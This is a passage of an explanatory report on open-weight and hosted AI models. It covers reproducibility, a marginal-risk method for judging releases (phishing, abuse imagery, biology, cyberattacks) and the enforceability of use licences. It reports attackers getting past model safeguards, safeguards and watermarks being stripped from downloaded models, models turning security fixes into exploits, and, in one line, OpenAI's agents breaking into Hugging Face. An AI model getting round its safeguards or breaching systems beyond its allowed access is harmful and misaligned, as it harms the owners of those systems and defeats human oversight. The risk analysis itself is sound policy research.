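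- **Same model, same method.** Another team sends the same questions to the same version of GPT-4. If it gets a figure far from 84%, somebody probably made a mistake.
- **Same method, new model.** The team sends the questions to a later version or to another company's model. This tests how widely the finding applies. A different figure would not show that the original was wrong.
- **New method.** The team tests the ability in another way, perhaps with different numbers. This tests whether the finding was about prime numbers at all or about a quirk of the questions.

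Other research depends on being able to repeat earlier experiments exactly. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* points out that a team that gets a different result from a newer model cannot tell whether the models differ or the original paper was flawed. Anyone with an open model's weights can rerun the original experiment to check, whereas the developer of a hosted model decides whether others can do so.

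### When a hosted model changes

The prime-number example comes from a real dispute. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 500 numbers, all of them prime. The March 2023 model labelled 97.6% correctly and the June model 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

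Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They tested 500 numbers that were not prime, and this time the June version did better, because it almost always answered "not prime" while the March version almost always answered "prime". Neither version was really checking. The March version would list the possible divisors, skip the divisions and answer that the number was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed GPT-4's behaviour (how it responds to a particular prompt), but that the test showed no loss of capability (what it is able to do).

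Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes. On the mixed list, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two teams had chosen different non-primes, so this result need not contradict the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent easy answers. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version could identify even numbers.

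Another of their results supports the reply. The 84% came from a prompt that asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, which the June version had stopped doing. When they asked for a plain yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. About three-quarters of the fall disappears when neither version reasons in steps, so most of the change was in whether GPT-4 followed the instruction to do so.

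The distinction doesn't help scientists much. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can ruin a carefully tuned procedure just as a loss of ability would. Michaelov and colleagues also note that both versions of GPT-3.5 in the study are no longer available, so nobody can now rerun the whole comparison.

Fixing the version solves only part of the problem, because the developer can still change a hosted product's filters, web search, hidden instructions or memory of earlier chats without altering the weights. If a chatbot gets better at arithmetic, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the model improved or the developer connected it to a calculator. Open weights let a researcher run the model without the rest of the product.

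### When a hosted model disappears

OpenAI's Codex was a version of GPT-3 that specialised in writing code. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would switch Codex off. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this a major strategic mistake because it shook developers' confidence in OpenAI as a platform.

AI Snake Oil found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which it considered an undercount. Its claim that "hundreds" of papers would become irreproducible is plausible, but the search didn't show that many. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but GPT-3.5 did worse than Codex in some settings, and no substitute could have reproduced the old results.

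After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep Codex running for researchers. "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. AI Snake Oil still criticized the offer, because researchers had to apply, OpenAI did not say who would qualify, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for just three months.

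Large developers now list their models' retirement dates on public pages, and OpenAI has offered GPT-4o in three dated versions, so researchers could report which one they used. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that lets users choose an exact version, promises to keep it available for a reasonable period, and gives some assurance that both will hold. Dong and colleagues attribute this reluctance to cost, since keeping each extra model online adds to a company's expenses.

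These decisions can affect a lot of research. Of the papers from 2023 onwards that Dong and colleagues examined, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They matched each model to the company's official dates and checked the model's status as of June 2026.

| Papers using a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one model marked for retirement or already retired | 14,723 | 71.6% |
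| At least one model already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6% figure is the most likely to mislead. It includes papers whose models still worked in June 2026 but were due to be retired, and papers that used one old model beside five current ones. The 6.6% figure is the share of papers for which nobody can rerun any of the closed-model experiments through an official service. It will grow as companies carry out the retirements they have announced. The true figures are probably higher, because only 14% of mentions gave an exact version and many papers said simply "ChatGPT".

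Model shutdowns are only one of the reasons researchers cannot repeat each other's work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Fucci, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced; two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not seem to reproduce at all. Open weights would not have supplied what the other 13 were missing.

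Hosted access can also end for reasons unrelated to a developer's plans. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. They add that safeguards against chemical and biological weapons can block legitimate chemists and biologists. A researcher who has already downloaded the weights faces neither problem.

Researchers disagree about what journals should do in the meantime. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that uses a closed model without dealing with these problems. Dong and colleagues think that reviewers should not reject papers on these grounds, but that authors should report the model's exact version, its retirement date and a plan for what happens afterwards, such as publishing the raw outputs. The second rule is more practical, because newly released closed models are sometimes what a researcher wants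 to study, and published outputs at least let readers check the analysis after the model is retired.

### Checking a proof without the model that found it

Some of what a closed model produces can still be trusted. Whether a proof is correct, for example, doesn't depend on who or what produced it. The OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture remains unreleased, but other people can check its main proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but they can do so by reading it.

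Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this kind of work, in which a model proposes a solution that people can verify by other means. But the proof alone is not enough to support claims about the model.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The conjecture is false | The proof and a copy of Lean |
| The model found the proof largely by itself | OpenAI's records of the work |
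| The model can solve other problems of similar difficulty | Hosted access, to set it new problems |
| A particular part of its training gave it this ability | Checkpoints, training data and code |

Readers cannot tell from the published proof how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. A single success shows that the ability exists but is little evidence of how reliable it is. Similarly, inspecting one good answer from a medical chatbot cannot establish that the chatbot usually gives safe advice, because that claim is about its overall behavior.

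Withholding a model therefore harms mathematics less than it harms the study of AI. Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, although only OpenAI can use the model to look for the next one. Researchers who want to know how a machine became able to do such mathematics have almost nothing to study.

### What weights leave out

Sceptics of "open" models object that weights alone do not make a model reproducible, because nobody can rebuild it without the training data and code. Ai2 makes the same complaint about releases that share only the end result.

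The objection about missing training data applies to remaking a model, but mostly not to rerunning an experiment on one. A team that wants to repeat a test of Llama 2 needs the Llama 2 file, the questions and the settings, but not the text that Meta trained it on. Different chips, software or rounding of the weights can still change a model's answers, and a developer may replace the file or take it down. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded a model and, if they can, to keep a copy.

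Even if anyone can rerun an experiment, missing training data can make its result hard to trust. Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical exam. If the exam questions were in its training text, it may have memorised the answers, and every team that repeats the test will get the same misleading 90%. Researchers need to search the training data to rule this out.

When everything about a model is public, others can check even its training. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) describes how engineers at Google retrained Olmo 3 7B with different chips and software, starting from Ai2's initial, untrained weights and using Ai2's public data. Over 1.41 million steps and about 5.9 trillion tokens, the new model's errors fell along nearly the same curve as the original's, and the two models also matched on text that neither had seen in training.

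At one point Google's version appeared to be doing better than the original. Tests on unseen text showed that a bug in the data-loading software had let the model memorise some of the data. The engineers could recognise the false improvement because Ai2 had published a detailed record to compare with.

They repeated only the first two of three stages of the initial training and had not yet run the later stages that turn such a model into a chatbot. They also had the use of Google's computers. Publishing the data and code makes it possible to reproduce a large model, but few universities could pay for a run of that size, and the largest Olmo 3 model is more than four times as big as the one they reproduced.

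Public funding may matter as much here as companies' release decisions. In 2025, Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure for science, according to its *Open by design* (2026). If such programmes keep producing good models, researchers will have models to examine whatever the leading companies decide, although they will still be unable to inspect the internals of the systems most people use.

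## How much danger does a release add?

Whether a developer should delay a release depends heavily on *p*, the chance that publishing the weights leads to a large loss. A model that explains how to make a poison hardly raises *p* if any library has the same explanation. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools, given existing defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but people who want models withheld can use the procedure just as well.

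The added danger depends on what a researcher compares the release with. The comparison can be with a world that has only search engines and older software, but a developer choosing between an API and a download needs to compare the download with hosted access to the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe. A November update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) notes that skilled attackers still got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

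### Targeted phishing, step by step

In targeted phishing, a criminal writes each email to suit one recipient, such as an accountant expecting an invoice from a particular supplier. Language models are good at this. Kapoor and colleagues assess misuses like this in six steps, which they adapted from how security engineers analyse threats.

One method for assessing how much danger a release adds starts by identifying the threat, including who the attackers are and what they can afford. Suppose a small gang emails accountants to trick them into paying false invoices. A state intelligence service would need a separate analysis, since it can already pay people to write good emails. The second step is to establish the existing risk, in this case how much such gangs stole before anyone could download a capable model. The third is to examine existing defences. Email providers scan messages and senders'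 traffic, and operating systems warn people about malicious downloads, whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, which would have to show that emails written with an open-weight model reach more inboxes, or fool more people, than the emails the gang would otherwise have sent. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond. For example, a company could require staff to phone a supplier before paying into a new account. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as that the gang is held back by a lack of well-written emails rather than a lack of ways to launder money.

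As an invented example of how much these steps matter, suppose filters normally stop 90% of the gang's emails and 5% of the people who receive one pay the gang.

| How the gang writes its emails | Sent per week | Delivered | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| With a hosted chatbot that refuses some requests | 15,000 | 1,500 | 75 |
| With an open-weight model | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
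| With an open-weight model, after filters adapt and stop 99% | 20,000 | 200 | 10 |

The open-weight model adds 95 victims a week compared with writing by hand, but only 25 compared with the chatbot, which cannot distinguish most false invoices from real ones. If the filters adapt to the larger number of messages, the model adds only five victims a week compared with writing by hand. Two researchers who agree on every number in the table could therefore report very different marginal risks, depending on which alternative they compare the model with and whether they assume the filters adapt.

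Real figures of this kind are hard to find. Hazell's 2023 study of phishing, which Kapoor and colleagues scored, described the threat clearly and gave examples of successful scams, but it did not estimate the total damage. Nor did it examine how well filters work or whether emails written with open models get past them. It discussed some new defences but left its assumptions unstated. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees clear evidence that attackers now use AI to improve phishing messages and clone websites. This evidence confirms the threat, but it doesn't measure how many more people fall for the emails or how many of the attackers needed a downloaded model.

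### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies in this way, each on a different misuse, and found six incomplete. One was the paper by Seger and colleagues that argues for withholding highly capable models. Its discussion of malware cited no attack that an open model had contributed to, and did not compare the models with what attackers could find online. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Its failure to show that *p* is large doesn't show that *p* is small.

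In October 2023, MIT researchers reported that open language models could give people information useful for making pandemic viruses, and they recommended what amounted to a ban on publishing weights. They had not checked how much of that information was already on the internet. RAND and OpenAI then ran studies that made this comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues call the MIT study a cautionary tale, but they also warn that a low marginal risk today does not prove that the risk will stay low.

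### Sexual images made without consent

In the one complete study, Thiel and colleagues (2023) found real added harm from computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, so the existing risk was low. But people made most of the computer-generated images with the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, and switched off the watermarks that might have identified them. The images also make it harder for moderators and police to find the real children who need help.

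Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sexual images of adults made without their consent. Before open-weight image models existed, people had made these images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler technology. Open weights then let people fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular person and share the result, so that others with no technical skill could make more images of that person. A company that hosts an image model can block at least some requests for such images.

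On the fifth step, the available defenses are limited. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them. Websites can remove models tailored to a particular victim, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images, but users can move to encrypted or anonymous services. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, based on evidence up to early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists such imagery among the well-documented harms of AI, along with scams and blackmail.

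This is the clearest case of harm following an open release, and a policy of withholding only the most capable models would probably not have stopped that release. Stable Diffusion harmed people one at a time, and the damage came nowhere near the yardstick of tens of thousands of deaths that Seger and colleagues suggest.

### What people feared from LLaMA

When copies of Meta's LLaMA language model spread across the internet in March 2023, many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, and they knew of no documented case of malicious use apart from a research study. They thought unreported cases were unlikely, because the press had covered plenty of careless or lazy uses, including students' essays and a news site's error-filled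 financial advice.

Their explanation was that better prose doesn't help with what propagandists and spammers find hard. Propagandists can already produce lies cheaply and struggle mainly to get people to believe them. Spammers need to find the few people gullible enough to pay, and some deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only those people reply.

Unusually for this debate, Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance what evidence should make people rethink the risk, namely a conspicuous absence of reports of malicious use over the next few months. A year later, the predicted explosion of misuse had not shown up in the record. Kapoor and colleagues still found the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse, and knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically.

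But the test was lenient. It lasted only months, involved a model that is very weak by current standards, and relied on somebody noticing any misuse. Misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model such as GPT-2 than for a hosted one.

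### A laboratory trial with novices

RAND and OpenAI had tested whether people could find information or write plans, but making a virus also takes manual skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that skill in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The help available to this second group was therefore roughly what a downloaded model of the same ability would provide.

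Between June and August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they made only a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

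The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, greatly overestimating both the novices' ability and the help they would get. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

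Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the group with models reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combines all the tasks. They estimate from it that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

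The main result is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is stronger evidence against the large effect that the forecasters expected than against a modest one, which could still matter if the possible loss is a pandemic.

Hong and colleagues also advise against using their figures as a worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the participants had four hours' training in using them. More practised users, or later models connected to laboratory software, might get much further. On the other hand, the trial provided equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain, and it split the work into separate tasks. Open-weight models are generally less than a year behind closed ones. If that is also true in biology, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those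 in the trial. The result may therefore be a fair guide to what the public already has, but it is not much of a guide to the models that developers are withholding at the end of 2026.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from the automatic discovery of software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Events in 2026 have cast doubt on those assumptions.

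Official tests show how quickly open-weight models have improved. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the previous November. Each run cost roughly $46. Nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show whether the same attack would succeed against a well-run company. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it appeared, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed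 Kimi K3 well below the frontier.

Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, and concluded that it significantly increases what malicious people can do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an experiment by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, points to the same conclusion. Mozilla publishes repairs to its Firefox browser before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a repair to work out what was broken. GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who only visited a malicious page.

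Security experts already knew about this gap between repair and update. The model made an existing kind of attack cheaper and reduced the skill it takes, without creating a new one. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

Evidence of actual attacks is thinner. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is software built around a model, so an open-source agent may have been running a closed model. By September, Sanabria had seen little sign that attackers were routinely using AI to find unknown flaws, probably because old, unrepaired ones still work.

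When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited it to selected users, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) compares such predictions with what happened after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he regarded as a model of the same class. More than a month after that release, he saw little public evidence of change and wrote that publishing Mythos in April would have been more or less fine.

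"Black October" followed, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, along with reports that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched. By the end of the month Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures are ambiguous, because a flaw can become public when a defender finds it or when an attacker uses it. There is no public count of the attacks that needed an open-weight model.

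GLM-5.3 may also be a weaker test of the April predictions than Lambert assumed. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AISI saw one of its largest ever jumps in ability with that model.

Defenders can download open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right, because most hospitals lack the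 AI engineers that Hugging Face has.

### How long defenders have

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates since 2025 in *Open-weight models*. The newest figure, dated 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, covers 17 tests.

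| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |
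| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The forum analysis suggests that some of the shorter figures understate the gap, because developers can prepare their models, deliberately or not, for public tests but not for private ones. Relying on a single test can also be badly misleading. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known software flaws, but Barry's broader index puts it months behind. For cyberattacks, a reasonable estimate of the gap is about half a year. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025.

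Defenders can do a lot in half a year if they have the stronger model. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Someone must still repair each flaw and get the repair to users, and the Firefox experiment shows how exposed users are in between. Software makers could shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering the update.

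Half a year is much less useful in biology, where new defences can take years. In any field, the time is wasted if the developer keeps the model entirely to itself, because defenders then cannot use the model to prepare.

### Whether withholding is futile

EleutherAI argued that withholding models was futile because somebody else would soon publish an equivalent. Measurements support this prediction, showing that for most abilities the public has been able to download a comparable model within a year, and often within months.

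Withholding a model can still be worthwhile even if a rival will later publish an equivalent. In the invented example of the decision rule, a six-month wait cost $1.2 billion, and the expected loss from release was $5 billion. If the rival will publish after those six months, waiting until then is worthwhile if the delay has at least a 24% chance of averting the loss. A chance that high is plausible when the danger comes from software flaws that programmers can find and repair, but much less plausible when it comes from a virus with no vaccine. Once the rival has published, further waiting gains very little.

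The rival's decision isn't inevitable either. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and some of them may hold back, as some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 did. Even Zhipu at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Ergo were the next best, Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi would by itself have given defenders 84 fewer days.

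The futility argument is strong for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Withholding one more ordinary image generator today, for example, would protect nobody. But the argument is weak for the models people most want to withhold, which are months ahead of every open one.

### A baseline that rises with every release

Judging releases by marginal risk can let the total risk build up, because each release becomes part of the "existing tools" against which people judge the next one. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 0.1%, and a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.05 points. Every release passes, and the yearly chance rises to 0.6% without anyone having decided that this level was acceptable.

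Defenders of the measure can reply that it correctly describes what each decision changes. Nobody can withdraw the first nine models, so blocking the tenth would lower the yearly chance only from 0.6% to 0.55%. Attributing the whole 0.6% to the tenth model would exaggerate what withholding it could achieve. The baseline can also fall as programmers repair flaws and DNA suppliers screen their customers, and an assessor who kept using an old baseline would miss the drop.

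The reply is sound for a single decision but sets no limit on the total risk. A regulator could measure both the risk each release adds and the rise in total risk since a fixed date, and put a ceiling on the total. The procedure does not rule this out, since Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines. They also say their framework is not a complete method for making release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A ceiling would be unfair to the tenth developer, who would have to withhold a model no worse than the nine already published, but governments accept the same unfairness when they cap the total pollution in a river.

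The baseline should also exclude releases that have not happened. If two companies each have a dangerous model ready and each assumes the other will release its model, both can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though their releases together create all of the danger.

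## Do restrictions on use hold once a model can be downloaded?

A developer that thinks releasing a model would add some danger, but not enough to justify withholding it, can publish the weights and forbid the harmful uses. Developers usually do this with a behavioural-use licence, a copyright licence that lets people copy and change a model but forbids listed uses. The developer writes and has to enforce the conditions, whereas purpose limitation is a legal duty. The developer also can't cut off access to a downloaded model, as it could if it hosted the model itself.

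### How a behavioural-use licence works

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) proposes licensing as an option between publishing a model unconditionally and withholding it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The paper includes a sample licence adapted from Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence.

Suppose the hospital that trained a model to detect depression from speech publishes it on these terms. Copyright normally stops people from copying a work without permission. The hospital gives everyone worldwide permission to copy, alter and pass on the model free of charge. It attaches a list of forbidden uses, such as assessing applicants for insurance. Anyone who passes on the model must include the complete licence, so the next user receives the same list.

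If an insurer breaks the terms, the hospital can withdraw its permission and demand that the insurer return or destroy every copy and confirm this in writing. The sample licence also lets the hospital announce the violation on its website for a year and notify the people affected. If the insurer carries on, the hospital can sue it for breach of contract and also for infringement, because the insurer is using the hospital's work without permission.

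### What the licences forbid

Contractor and colleagues suggested basing licence clauses on a model's known weaknesses. In one of their examples, the licence for a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States would forbid using it to make forecasts for anywhere else. Such a clause comes close to writing an operational design domain into a contract. For general-purpose models, developers have mostly adopted looser clauses that list things nobody should do with any model.

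The BigScience project's licence for its multilingual model BLOOM forbids using it to break the law, spread verifiably false information, or predict whether someone will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion 2's licence prohibits harassing people, exploiting a group's vulnerabilities in ways likely to hurt its members, and spreading falsehoods to harm others. Meta's terms for Llama 2 include a similar list and a commercial condition that requires an extra licence once the model has more than 700 million monthly users.

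In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared 77 use clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, most had one on privacy, and only some covered health care or military use. A few clauses contain exceptions. One forbids medical advice from an unaccredited system unless a medical professional oversees it or the work is internal research under independent supervision.

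Small differences in wording can affect which uses are forbidden. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta's policy also forbids facilitating harassment. Someone who built a tool for writing abusive messages, but never sent one, would more clearly break Meta's terms. Vague wording is a bigger problem. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for JSON, a widely used data format, which requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", a condition most users can persuade themselves they meet.

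### How many models carry them

Many of these licences are Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. Those with "OpenRAIL" in their name forbid certain uses but otherwise let anyone use, change and share the model, including commercially. In September 2022, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, 41,700 of the 174,163 licensed repositories had one, or 24.0%. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1%. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence.

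Much of this growth came from a few prominent models and the many variants people made from them. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, which is unsurprising given Stable Diffusion. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads.

The 2024 study also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another thought that users would struggle to tell one modified licence from another. McDuff and colleagues therefore recommended a standard set of clauses for developers to choose from, and designed a website that assembles the licence. People used it to create 308 licences in its first 14 months.

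*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% (about 79,000) had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had open-source licences. The paper describes adoption of behavioural-use licences as increasing, which is true of the number of models, but their share had roughly halved since January 2024.

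Some developers have changed their minds about restricting use. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with restrictions on use, switched to an open-source licence, and then returned to restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but published the later R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use it for anything. McDuff and colleagues think such switches reflect uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. Switching to a permissive licence also weakens the older restrictions, because anyone whose plans would breach V3's terms can use R1 instead.

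### A research condition and a leaked file

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to people who applied for them, and only for research, but they leaked publicly about a week later.

The condition relied on checking who received the file and on each recipient's promise to use it only for research. People who downloaded a leaked copy had not been checked and had made no promise. This could have happened even if Meta chose its researchers well. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of passing the file on, deliberately or by accident. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 100 recipients it is about 90%. A developer can therefore contain the file for a while by approving few people, but this limits how many can do the research.

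Once a model can be downloaded, restrictions on its use last only as long as every recipient keeps the file private. They can still delay the model's spread, and they may bind the people who signed them. But the developer cannot rely on the model's refusals as a backup, because people can remove safeguards trained into downloadable weights.

### Whether the terms travel with the model

An OpenRAIL licence avoids the problem of leaks by letting anyone share the file. But it depends on each person who shares the file passing on the terms too, which people often fail to do.

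Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 routes from a dataset, through a model on Hugging Face, to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. Where every step had a recognisable licence label, they checked whether the label carried over. Labels for AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licences, carried over from model to application only 4.2% of the time. In 77.9% of cases, the application had a permissive label instead. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has an OpenRAIL licence, but 314 of the 321 labelled applications built on it had dropped that label.

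Unfamiliarity probably explains part of this. Copyleft licences, which require people to share derived software on the same terms, kept their label 39.0% of the time at the same step. Programmers have had tools for tracking those licences for decades, but no comparable tool warns them that a model's licence bans a use such as surveillance.

The figures describe labels rather than legal text, so an application's label may refer only to its own code while the model's terms appear in another file. The study also covers only the 7% or so of Hugging Face models whose developers declare their training data. Broader studies had similar findings, though. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift toward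 permissive terms when people on Hugging Face made new models from old ones, and attributed it to pressures toward openness that outweigh the fear of being sued.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

In principle, a model's licence should still bind people who receive the model without it. Suppose a clinic downloads the hospital's depression model, strips out the licence and gives the file to the insurer. The insurer never agreed to the licence, but if the model is a copyrighted work, the insurer needs permission to copy it, and the only permission available comes with the hospital's conditions. This is how open-source software licences apply to people who never agreed to them.

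The argument fails if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, and lawyers have good reasons to think nobody does. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that weights are probably functional, more like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs than a piece of writing. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) also classes them as functional rather than expressive. Chae and colleagues add that copyright requires a human author, while an algorithm sets the weights, though they note that there is no settled precedent.

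Without copyright, the owner must rely mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. The table shows the likely legal position in the United States.

| Who breaks the terms | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who clicked to accept them | Breach of contract and infringement | Breach of contract, unless copyright law overrides the term |
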